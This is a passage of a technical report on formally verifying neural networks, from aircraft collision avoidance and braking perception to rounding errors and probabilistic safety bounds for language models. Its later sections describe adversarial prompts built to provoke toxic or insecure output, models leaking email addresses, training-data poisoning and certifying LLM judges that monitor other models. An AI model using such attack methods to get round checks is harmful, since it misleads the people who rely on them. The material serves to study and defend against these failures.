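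The result does not extend much further. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the proof failed, and after refining the grid the researchers found a collision with the original networks at 964.1 ft/s. It only narrowly counted as a collision, because the aircraft were 498.5 ft apart when they reached the same altitude. Slow aircraft can also be safe if the intruder is slow too. With the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 ft/s, the proof took about a minute.

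These proofs apply only to the networks with the rounding step. Without it, a network may give different advice at a state's exact values than at the rounded ones, and Bak and Tran state that the original system may be unsafe even if the rounded one is safe. Engineers could install the same rounding step in the aircraft so that the proofs would apply to the controller in use, though this usually reduces performance slightly.

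The analysis also checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 ft/s cross the 1,000-ft-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so a collision could begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. Even then, the proof would assume that the intruder never turns and that the sensors are always accurate.

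The networks approximate an early prototype. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites the industry standard for ACAS Xu, which dates from December 2020, several years after researchers began testing these networks. Neither the collisions nor the proof necessarily applies to the system in that standard.

### Working back from the requirement

In conventional aviation engineering, engineers start with a requirement for the whole system. Clavière and colleagues give the example of keeping the probability of a catastrophic failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. Engineers then refine the requirement into a complete specification for each component. Clavière and colleagues argue that this refinement usually fails for a neural network, because its expected behaviour consists of a set of examples. They therefore analyse the whole system without specifying the network separately. An engineer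 can also leave the network's task undefined and work out only what the rest of the system needs from it.

Automatic braking shows how this works. Suppose a car travels towards a stationary obstacle at no more than 20 m/s. A network estimates the distance from each camera image, and the car brakes whenever the estimate is below 40 m. At most half a second passes between one image and the moment when the brakes respond to the next, and the brakes slow the car by at least 8 m/s². In half a second the car covers up to 10 m, and it then needs up to

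20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

to stop. It is therefore safe as long as every image that fails to trigger the brakes comes from more than 35 m away. The network has to meet only this condition:

for every image from a distance of 35 m or less, the estimate is below 40 m.

This is much weaker than requiring a correct estimate. At 20 m, an estimate of 39 m is good enough. Beyond 35 m, no estimate can cause a crash, although a low one makes the car brake needlessly. At 34 m, however, an overestimate of 6 m can be fatal, so engineers should concentrate their tests around this distance. The linking assumptions concern the car's speed, delay and brakes, all of which engineers can measure.

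The condition still refers to real images, so a verifier cannot check it. Researchers therefore use a perception contract, which lists the outputs the perception system may give in each state. In the example, the contract allows any estimate below 40 m when the true distance is 35 m or less, and any estimate when the distance is greater. A contract splits the safety argument into two claims. The first is that the system stays safe whichever permitted output it receives, which engineers can prove without considering any images. The second is that the real perception system always keeps to the contract in a stated range of environments, for which engineers usually rely on data.

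According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have used contracts built from data to prove that a car stays in its lane. Such a proof is only as strong as the evidence that the contract holds on the road. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed a landing aircraft and a drone flying through gates. Their method identifies the conditions in which the contract guarantees safety, and it can also find conditions that may violate it, such as a low sun.

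### Replacing the camera with an image generator

If engineers want to include perception in the proof, they need a mathematical description of the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, by Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), uses a second neural network for this purpose, much like the generators of altered photographs described earlier for classifiers. (The first author is Sydney Katz, whereas Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

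In one example, a small aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network receives a wing-camera image reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the direction it is pointing. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. To prove anything about this network directly, one would have to define which combinations of 128 pixel values look like a runway.

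Katz and colleagues instead trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller's network gives a single network with four inputs, which is small enough to verify.

The researchers divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network could produce. The researchers used these angles to work out which cells the aircraft might be in at the next step. A cell is safe if no sequence of steps from it leads off the runway. All cells on the runway were safe except some in which the aircraft was near the edge and pointing away from the centre. The researchers also showed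 that an aircraft starting on the runway within 10 degrees of the right heading would be near the centre line within 16 seconds and would stay there.

These guarantees cover only the images the generator can produce. Its training images all came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They also excluded the extreme values of the two extra inputs, where the generator often produced images with visible faults.

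To measure how well the generator covers the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. Most were close, but an exact match is very unlikely. This leaves a gap even on the original stretch of runway, because a network can respond differently to two nearly identical images. Local robustness could help, because a proof that also covered a ball around every generated image would apply to the real image if the ball were large enough to reach it. Katz and colleagues mention combining the two kinds of variation as future work. Even then, the distances would not show how far the generator is from images of another runway, because they were measured on training images.

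*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the same idea to emergency braking. It analyses a car that approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and divides these starting states into 10,000 cells. With an existing generator of grey images, an earlier method had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. The paper's method decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash in the other 3,464, in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

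No controller could have prevented most of these crashes. In the researchers' model, the car can slow down by at most 7.93 m/s². One can calculate from this limit that stopping in time is impossible from about 32 per cent of the starting states, while crashes account for 35 per cent of the cells. An engineer who saw only the total might blame the network for crashes caused by the car's limited braking.

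The complete result also depends on a poor generator. Its pictures scored 0.449 for structural similarity to frames from the driving simulator, where 1 means identical images. Akinwande and colleagues trained a better generator for colour images, which scored 0.823. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so researchers can state the range of conditions a proof covers. Using this generator, they decided just over 80 per cent of the cells. Nearly all the remaining cells had not yet been analysed.

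For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the network that estimates distance with one that is easier to verify. In a test limited to about 10 hours, the easier network allowed proofs for 120 cells, compared with 10 for a network of the original type and size. But its average error was 0.38 m instead of 0.17 m. Engineers who need a proof may therefore choose a less accurate network. Akinwande and colleagues also acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

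### Single-step properties that cover the future

The taxiing analysis follows the system from one step to the next. Sometimes a property of a single step is enough to establish how the system behaves at all later steps. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If this number falls at every step, the system keeps getting closer to the goal, as measured by the function.

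Take a simplified aircraft whose only state is its distance p from the centre line, in metres, and suppose that a network's command moves it by u(p) before the next step. With |p| as the Lyapunov function, the requirement is |p + u(p)| < |p|. For an aircraft between 0.1 and 10 m to the right of the line, this means

−2p < u(p) < 0,

and the condition on the left is the mirror image. Both limits are linear, so a standard verifier can check them on a single run of the network. If they hold, an aircraft that starts within 10 m of the line never gets further away than it began, however long it taxis. Very close to the line, the required improvement becomes too small to prove. The engineer therefore checks separately that an aircraft within 0.1 m stays within 0.1 m.

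The property checked here is open-loop, but together with the model of the aircraft's motion it implies the closed-loop requirement. Finding a suitable function is the hard part, because a real aircraft also has a heading, and steering towards the line may temporarily take it further off course in another respect. Researchers often train another neural network as the function and then verify it. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) does this for a related function, which separates the states where the system can remain safe from those where it cannot.

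Collision avoidance allows a similar argument. Engineers first prove, without reference to any network, that an aircraft stays safe indefinitely if it always chooses from a certain set of actions. The verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses from that set. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this approach to networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend. It reports that the method can be more efficient than following the system through time, because the verifier does not have to analyse the network and the aircraft's motion together.

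### What closed-loop tools can handle

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools that follow a whole system through time. They start with a set of possible states, calculate a set certain to contain every state after the next step, and continue from there. Any overestimate in one step carries over to the next. If each step made the set 10 per cent too wide, after 50 steps it would be more than 100 times as wide as necessary.

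Four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems in 2026, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The table gives some of the results.

| Problem | Controller's hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead slows down | 5 layers of 20 neurons (as described) | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
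| Drone rises to a given height and stays there | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 neurons | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s and CORA in 412 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2 layers of 64 neurons | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft approaches another to dock | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 40 s | No tool proved it |

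None of the controllers has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, whereas verifiers can handle larger networks when they analyse the network alone. The starting states can be limited too. JuliaReach, another of the tools, proved the drone problem only after shrinking the range of each uncertain starting value to a hundredth of its original width. The problems were the same as in 2025, and the tools proved and refuted essentially the same ones. Changing the controller can help more than changing the tool. Training the robot's network on whole sets of inputs instead of single points cut CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.

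In one problem, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid an intruder. The requirement covers every way the pilot might respond to the advice. Some tools cannot handle all these choices efficiently, so the organisers allow them to assume that the pilot always gives either a middling response or the one that takes the aircraft closest to the intruder. The results cover ten seconds and assume that the initial difference in altitude is known to within 4 ft. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for two of four initial climb rates with the middling response, but for only one with the worse response. The aircraft is unsafe with the worse response at the other rate, −22.5 ft/s.

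The controller's timing can also change the result. In a pendulum benchmark, three tools modeled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and holding it in between, as the benchmark specifies, and all three proved that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles in time. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that updates continuously, and it found a violation. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the different results to this difference in timing. The network was the same in both cases, so an engineer cannot apply either result without knowing how the real controller is timed.

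## From the deployed network to the version that is checked

A proof applies to the network given to the verifier and to arithmetic as the verifier models it. The program in the car or aircraft can differ in both. Researchers may have replaced the network with one that is easier to verify. The running program also rounds its numbers, while most verifiers model arithmetic as exact.

### What the competitions check

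The VNN-COMP competition is a good public record of what verifiers can handle. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related queries, and the organisers run every tool on them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted to include in the regular track, and 9 in an extended track.

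Judging by their descriptions, ten of the 25 benchmarks test whether a classification or detection stays correct around one reference input. Seven of these use small pixel changes, and the other three use camera movements, learned distortions of digits, and boxes around sentences. Two more benchmarks combine robustness with other properties, ten test something else, and three have no description.

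Local robustness makes up a larger share of individual queries, about two thirds of the 3,373 in the 2026 regular track, according to the figures in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The chatbot filters of Casadio and colleagues alone account for 1,080 of them.

### Networks changed to suit the verifier

Many proposers had to adapt their task before the tools could accept it. Some of these changes are harmless. For example, the older version of the VNN-LIB format could not express a comparison between a network's output and its input, so a benchmark based on the aircraft-taxiing network adds a connection that carries the inputs through to the output. This does not change the steering angle, so a proof also applies to the original network.

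Other changes produce a different network. In a learned index, neural networks predict where a database has stored a record. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, where the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. The version that is checked uses one larger network trained to do the whole job, because this switching was inconvenient for verifiers or unsupported. A proven limit on the larger network's error does not apply to the tree, because separately trained networks make different mistakes.

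The benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, changes both the network and the query. Its networks have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The smallest of the original vision transformers, introduced by Dosovitskiy and colleagues in 2020, had 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The benchmark also replaces layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales numbers by a quantity that depends on the current input, which makes it hard to bound. Batch normalisation uses fixed constants after training, so it is a simple linear step. The benchmark's networks classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

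The proposers chose a radius of 1/255 for the queries, the smallest possible change in an ordinary image file. They removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample and every image that a simple bound-propagation method could verify. They then picked 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

In the power-grid benchmark, a network predicts how to run a grid for a given demand. The property to be proved is that small changes in demand do not make the prediction violate limits, such as those on voltage, by more than a set tolerance. The proposers acknowledge that their changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws. They also adjusted the size of the changes and the tolerance until a simple attack no longer found a counterexample. This tuning makes the queries suitably hard, but a grid operator would set the tolerance by what the equipment can withstand.

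A benchmark on drone stability also replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. Its proofs therefore apply to a drone that moves exactly as this network predicts. The benchmark on camera movements is meant for indoor robots, but its typical movements are shifts of 0.01 millimetres or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A robot that rolls forward one centimetre moves its camera a thousand times as far as such a shift.

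Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, slightly reduces the need to adapt tasks by allowing non-linear conditions and properties that involve several networks. All the benchmarks in that year's regular track were available in the new format, but the descriptions of the adaptations above had not changed.

### What a solved benchmark shows

In the competition, a tool solves a query by giving the right answer, which may be a counterexample. The table shows results on four of the 2025 benchmarks for α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025 and 2026.

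| Benchmark | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned index and similar networks | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbot filters | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small colour photographs, 100 classes | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image classifiers with three kinds of training | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |

The tool solved every query about the chatbot filters, but in 60 per cent of them the property was false. A query counts as solved whether the property turns out to be true or false, so a company that reports "100 per cent solved" has not reported how often its network is robust.

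Filtering queries can also hide how many images are verified overall. Suppose an attack finds counterexamples for 300 of 1,000 images, and a simple method verifies another 500. The benchmark keeps the other 200, and a tool verifies half of them, bringing the total verified to 600. For a second network, the attack succeeds on 600 images, the simple method verifies 100, and the tool again verifies half of the remaining 300. The total is now only 250, but the tool's success rate on the benchmark is 50 per cent in both cases.

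To apply a result about the substitute to the deployed network, an engineer needs an assumption about how closely the two networks agree. If each score differs by at most δ between them on every input in the set, a lead of more than 2δ for the correct label in the substitute guarantees the same label in the deployed network. A verifier could in principle check the agreement by analysing both networks together, as in the two-copy method for global robustness. But if the deployed network is simple enough for that, the engineer can probably verify it directly. Testing the agreement on sample inputs is easier but gives only statistical evidence. Counterexamples are simpler to transfer, because the engineer can check them by running them on the deployed network.

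Another option is to deploy the network that was easy to verify. This usually reduces accuracy, as it did with the distance-estimating network for emergency braking. For a benchmark added in 2026, the proposer used state-of-the-art methods to train image classifiers for provable robustness.

| Dataset and radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
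| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Even for these networks and wider versions of them, α,β-CROWN reached the 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of 60,000 queries.

The benchmark networks are also smaller than many networks in use. The largest in either year's competition is VGGNet-16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion, nearly 1,300 times as many. But the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGGNet-16 queries change only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs in a fixed state. The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters, but their queries change every pixel and involve more complicated operations.

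### Exact sums and machine sums

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only every second whole number at best, so 16,777,217 is rounded. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions and on the format.

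| Calculation | Exact result | 32-bit result | 64-bit result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron adds up weighted inputs, often hundreds of them. Graphics processors split such sums among many processing units, and the order of the additions may differ between devices or even between runs on the same device. The resulting rounding errors are normally much smaller than in this example, but they can still make a proved property false for the deployed network.

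*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. But in 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, while x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The computer rounds up the sum 1 + 15.00000286, so the division comes out slightly too low. A proof that SoftSign never decreases, though correct for the formula, therefore does not hold for the program.

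Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, separate two claims that a verifier might make. Let f(x) be the exact lead of the correct label over another label, and let M(x) be the set of all values that a given machine might return for it. The first claim is

for every x in X, f(x) ≥ 0,

and the second is

for every x in X that the machine can represent, and every z in M(x), z ≥ 0.

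Sound verifiers prove the first claim, but the safety of the running system depends on the second. Many verifiers account for rounding, but only in their own calculations. They round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between them. For the second row of the table, this gives an interval from 1 to 1. A machine that adds the numbers in the order of the first row returns 0, which is outside the interval. A verifier that calculated with unlimited precision would have the same problem.

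The interval does contain the machine's result if the verifier uses the machine's format and order. In the first row, the sum in brackets lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so the final result lies between 0 and 2. If the order can vary, the verifier needs the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Ten numbers can be added in about 34 million ways, and Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the machine's output is computationally much harder than bounding the exact output.

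Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs on which networks violated robustness claims that a verifier had proved. Szász and colleagues found that, for every verifier they tested, actual outputs could fall outside the proved bounds. Both teams set out to break the claims, so their results do not show how often ordinary networks fail this way.

### Disagreements about counterexamples

Rounding problems arose in the 2025 competition without anyone trying to cause them. The organisers found that a network could give different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware, so the counterexample might violate the property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the regular track twice, first accepting a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly in their own environment, and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

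With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, and each could make another tool's claimed proof count as an error. The number of incorrect results, including missing counterexamples, rose from 62 to 495. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and is not sound. The combined number for the other tools rose from 7 to 58.

Rounding may not explain all of these conflicts. On the 200 queries about small colour photographs, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so they contradicted each other at least 19 times. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and this method may have caused the contradictions. In the whole regular track, NNV had no errors under the exact scoring and 19 under the scoring with a tolerance.

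The organisers changed the rule for 2026 because a tolerance can make a true property count as false. If the property is y > 0 and the smallest possible y is 0.0000005, the property holds, but a tolerance of one millionth would accept that output as a violation. A counterexample must now satisfy the input conditions exactly. The organisers run it on a CPU with fixed software versions, and it can refute another tool's proof only if the output in that run violates the property exactly. A counterexample whose output misses a violation by at most 0.0001 still earns full points but does not count against other tools. The organisers admit that their reference computation also rounds, so a borderline counterexample may be valid in their environment and invalid in another.

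Verifiers can also contain programming errors. Two of the benchmarks test for this with queries whose answers the proposers already know or with counterexamples that are hard to find. These checks have become more relevant now that developers can write verifiers with AI coding tools. The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code.

### Remedies and their costs

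One remedy is to calculate bounds that include the machine's rounding errors. A standard result limits the error of a sum for every possible order of additions. For n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about

n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × (sum of the absolute values of the products).

If a neuron adds 1,000 products whose absolute values sum to 100, rounding changes its result by at most about 0.006. The actual error is usually far smaller because rounding errors partly cancel, and the bound gets looser with each layer. The bound also assumes that the software adds up these products. Some libraries compute convolutions, the main operation in image networks, with faster methods that round differently. Among the competition tools, PyRAT is claimed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic, but its developers limited this claim to CPUs in 2026. Users who want this guarantee may therefore have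 to give up the speed of a graphics processor.

Engineers can also verify the program instead of the mathematical network. Standard network files do not specify details such as the order of additions, but program code can. Numerical errors have caused serious accidents in conventional systems, including the loss of a 370-million-dollar rocket, and tools for checking ordinary software already account for rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 examples written in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer to each example in advance, in some cases because they had tried every possible input.

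On average, the tools answered 11 per cent of the examples correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. About one answer in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh hardly helped. Even a successful proof would apply only to the C code, so the engineer would still have to assume that the compiler preserves its behaviour.

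A third approach is to fix the number format, the order of operations, the software versions and the hardware. Each input then has only one possible output, and the verifier can follow the same sequence of operations. The system may run more slowly, since parallel hardware is fast partly because it can run operations in any order, and any software update requires a new check. Bak and Tran's search for aircraft collisions would benefit from this approach because it runs the networks on a finite set of rounded inputs. If those runs use the aircraft's own software and hardware, the results include its rounding errors.

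Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order unless a number becomes too large to store. Converting the network to this format changes its weights and may reduce its accuracy, so the verifier must check the converted network.

The simplest remedy is a safety margin on the output. If rounding can change each score by at most 0.01, the engineer asks the verifier to prove that the correct label leads by more than 0.02 instead of more than 0. This condition is still linear, so standard tools accept it. Some true properties will fail this stricter check, such as one where the smallest lead in the ball is 0.015. Justifying the figure of 0.01 is the difficult part. Comparing the deployed program with a high-precision calculation on many inputs gives a realistic estimate but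 no guarantee. A calculated upper bound on the rounding error may be so large that few properties can be proved.

### When rounding matters

Rounding is harmless when the verified margin is much larger than the rounding error. If a pedestrian detector's correct label leads by at least 0.5 throughout the ball and rounding changes the scores by about 0.00001, rounding will not change the label. But an engineer can't tell the margin from a result of "proved", because verifiers usually stop once they have shown that the lead is positive. They may have established a lead of only 0.000001 even where the true lead is 0.5. An engineer who needs a certain margin has to specify it in the query.

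Some properties leave no margin. If an engineer looks for the largest radius at which a network is robust, some input at that radius has two labels that are almost tied, and rounding can change which one is output. Reducing the radius slightly may restore a margin, which the verifier can then check. The SoftSign property has the same difficulty, because two nearly equal inputs have nearly equal outputs. The engineer could allow the output to fall by a tiny amount, if the application can tolerate that.

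The size of rounding errors also depends on the number format. Some hardware uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time and energy. A single rounding error in the 16-bit format bfloat16 can be about 65,000 times as large as in the 32-bit format, so a margin that was large enough with 32-bit numbers may be too small.

Typical error sizes are no help when the engineer does not trust the network's supplier. A supplier who wants the network to violate the proved property when it runs will not supply a typical network. The engineer then needs a proved limit on the error in the environment where the network will run.

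## Language models and requirements that have no formal statement

A pedestrian detector has one task, and people mostly agree on whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. A general-purpose language model answers questions on any subject, and its developers want it to meet requirements such as "does not help someone cause mass harm". A person who reads a whole answer may still be unable to tell whether it meets that requirement.

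### Why the text is not enough

Suppose two people ask a model how to grow a certain bacterium, using the same words, and get the same answer. One runs a hospital laboratory and the other wants to poison a reservoir. A verifier can only check a condition on the prompt and the response, so it gives the same result for both conversations, although the answer helps to cause harm in only one. No condition on the text is therefore equivalent to the requirement that the model not help cause harm.

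What people later do with a model's answers adds to the difficulty. A user can ask for the steps of a plan in separate, harmless conversations and combine the answers afterwards. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Andrew Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A chatbot's developer can't know whether a reader will post an answer on social media, use it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context.

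An engineer could look for a stronger property that implies the requirement. For example, "the model always gives the same fixed refusal" is easy to state and prove, but a model that satisfies it is useless. Developers therefore settle for proxies, such as a list of forbidden strings or the score of a second model trained to recognise harmful text.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that every specification of harm must be incomplete. Let O stand for whether something is truly harmful and I for what the specification says about it. The entropy H(O) measures our uncertainty about O, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of it the specification removes. Young's claim is

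I(O; I) < H(O).

By definition, the left side equals H(O) minus the uncertainty that remains once the specification is known, so the inequality means only that some uncertainty remains. Young derives it from a standard theorem and the assumption that harm is external to the specification. The theorem alone would also allow the two sides to be equal, so the strict inequality depends on the assumption. The two questions about the bacterium support that assumption for specifications that refer only to text.

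### Proofs about changed words

Researchers have adapted local robustness to text by limiting how many words or tokens may change. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The bound-propagation methods used for image classifiers are hard to scale to large models, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

The difficulty starts with attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. A language model has many attention heads, each of which does this separately. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves upper limits on how far one head's output can move in a chosen direction when the vectors that represent its input tokens vary within given sets. Computing the exact limit is NP-hard even with only two tokens if the vector that determines where the head attends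 can also vary. If that vector is fixed, computing the exact limit takes polynomial time when the sets are boxes or ellipsoids.

Ataei tested the method on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The method's limits were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from CROWN-type bound propagation. But each proof covers only one head, and the varying vectors need not correspond to any words.

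For whole models, researchers mostly use randomised smoothing. They run the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and take a majority vote. A simple version of the argument hides each word independently with probability β. If an attacker replaces r words, the random process hides all of them with probability β^r, and in those cases the attack makes no difference. A label that won a share p of the votes on the original text therefore keeps at least

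p − (1 − β^r)

on the altered one. With p = 0.9 and β = 0.9, the label keeps at least 56 per cent after four replacements, so it still wins. After five, the guaranteed share is 49 per cent and the proof fails. The model also has to answer from about a tenth of the words. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the model, and because p comes from sampling, it holds only with high confidence.

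*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to the model behind an early version of ChatGPT. It uses 1,000 altered copies of each input and draws the replacement words mainly from a dictionary of synonyms. The tasks include judging the tone of film reviews, sorting news stories and solving school mathematics problems. Each of these has one right answer, so it is sensible to require that the answer stay the same. The certificate shows security only if synonyms preserve the meaning and attackers change only a few words, so it does not cover an attacker who adds a paragraph of instructions.

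A guarantee that the answer stays the same is less useful for open-ended text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) concerns attackers who corrupt a limited amount of a model's training data. One of its certificates guarantees that no token of the output changes. According to the paper, this treats every change in wording as harmful, so the paper also defines a weaker property, that the attacker cannot force a particular harmful output. To use this weaker property, someone must list the harmful outputs in advance.

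### Bounds on what a model will write

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses, so the natural property to verify is a limit on the probability of a bad response.

Sampling a model's responses gives only a weak limit on the probability of harm, as it did for random test images. Even after 1,000 harmless responses, the probability of a harmful one could still be a few in a thousand. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead search the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and add up their exact probabilities. The total never exceeds the true probability of harm, even if the search misses many harmful responses, so this method can show that a model is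 unsafe but not that it is safe.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper limits on the probability that a language model's response is acceptable. The search explores the most probable beginnings of a response first, and a fixed program called an oracle accepts or rejects each completed response. Suppose the oracle has accepted a polite refusal that has probability 0.6 and rejected a toxic sentence that has probability 0.25, leaving 0.15 unresolved. The probability of an acceptable response then lies between 0.6 and 0.75. These limits are deterministic and remain valid whenever the search stops.

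For a model, a prompt p and an oracle Φ, the property that counts as "safe" is

the probability that the response to p satisfies Φ is at least 0.9.

A prompt is "risky" if the program proves that the probability is below 0.9, and "open" if it proves neither. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined an ordinary benchmark request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. For code, the oracle checked for patterns associated with security flaws. For toxicity, it rejected any response that a classifier called Detoxify scored at 0.5 or higher.

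| Model | Parameters | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

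A prompt took about two minutes. With the same computing budget, a random-sampling method proved 34 toxicity prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 279.

These models are far larger than the networks in the verification competitions. The method can handle them because it runs the model and tracks the probabilities instead of reasoning about the weights. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on how many responses are plausible. That number grows quickly with length, and Wadhwa and colleagues capped responses at 32 tokens for these two tasks, which is a sentence or two. Instructions for causing serious harm would usually be much longer.

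A "safe" verdict supports the requirement "users do not get toxic text from this model" only if several assumptions hold. Detoxify must classify toxic text correctly, users must send these prompts, and the deployed model must use the same weights, length limit and sampling settings. A failure rate of one in ten must also be acceptable. If a model gives a toxic response 9 per cent of the time, a user who sends the prompt 50 times has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees depend on the chosen oracle.

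A "risky" verdict needs less support because the search has found actual responses that the oracle rejects, and a person can read them to check whether the oracle was right. The method is therefore better at proving that a model should not be released than that it should be.

### From one prompt to many

Nobody can check every prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Researchers therefore make statements about prompts drawn from a probability distribution. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example statement that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 when the prompt comes from a stated distribution of attempts to elicit harm.

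Wadhwa and colleagues turn their results into such a certificate. They drew the 300 prompts for each task at random from all pairings of their requests with their hostile instructions, so the share of risky prompts in the sample limits the share among all the pairings. The property has the form

a random prompt from the distribution is proved risky with probability at least q.

With 95 per cent confidence, q for toxicity is 14 per cent for Qwen3-4B, 26 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B and between 83 and 90 per cent for the other three models. In a third task, the models completed lists of email addresses from a leaked archive. For each of the five models, at least 42 per cent of the prompts had a more than 10 per cent chance of revealing a real address.

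The same arithmetic can support a claim of safety. Qwen3-4B was safe on 142 of the 300 toxicity prompts, which implies that it is safe on at least 41 per cent of the distribution. As with random samples of images, the result applies to ordinary use only if real prompts resemble the distribution, which here consists entirely of attacks. It also gives little assurance against a determined attacker.

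*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) makes a similar assumption explicit. It certifies the error rate of a "judge", a language model that monitors another's output, provided that future conversations come from the same distribution as the certified sample. That distribution includes the monitored model's responses, so a new version of that model may require a new certificate.

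### Filters and circuits

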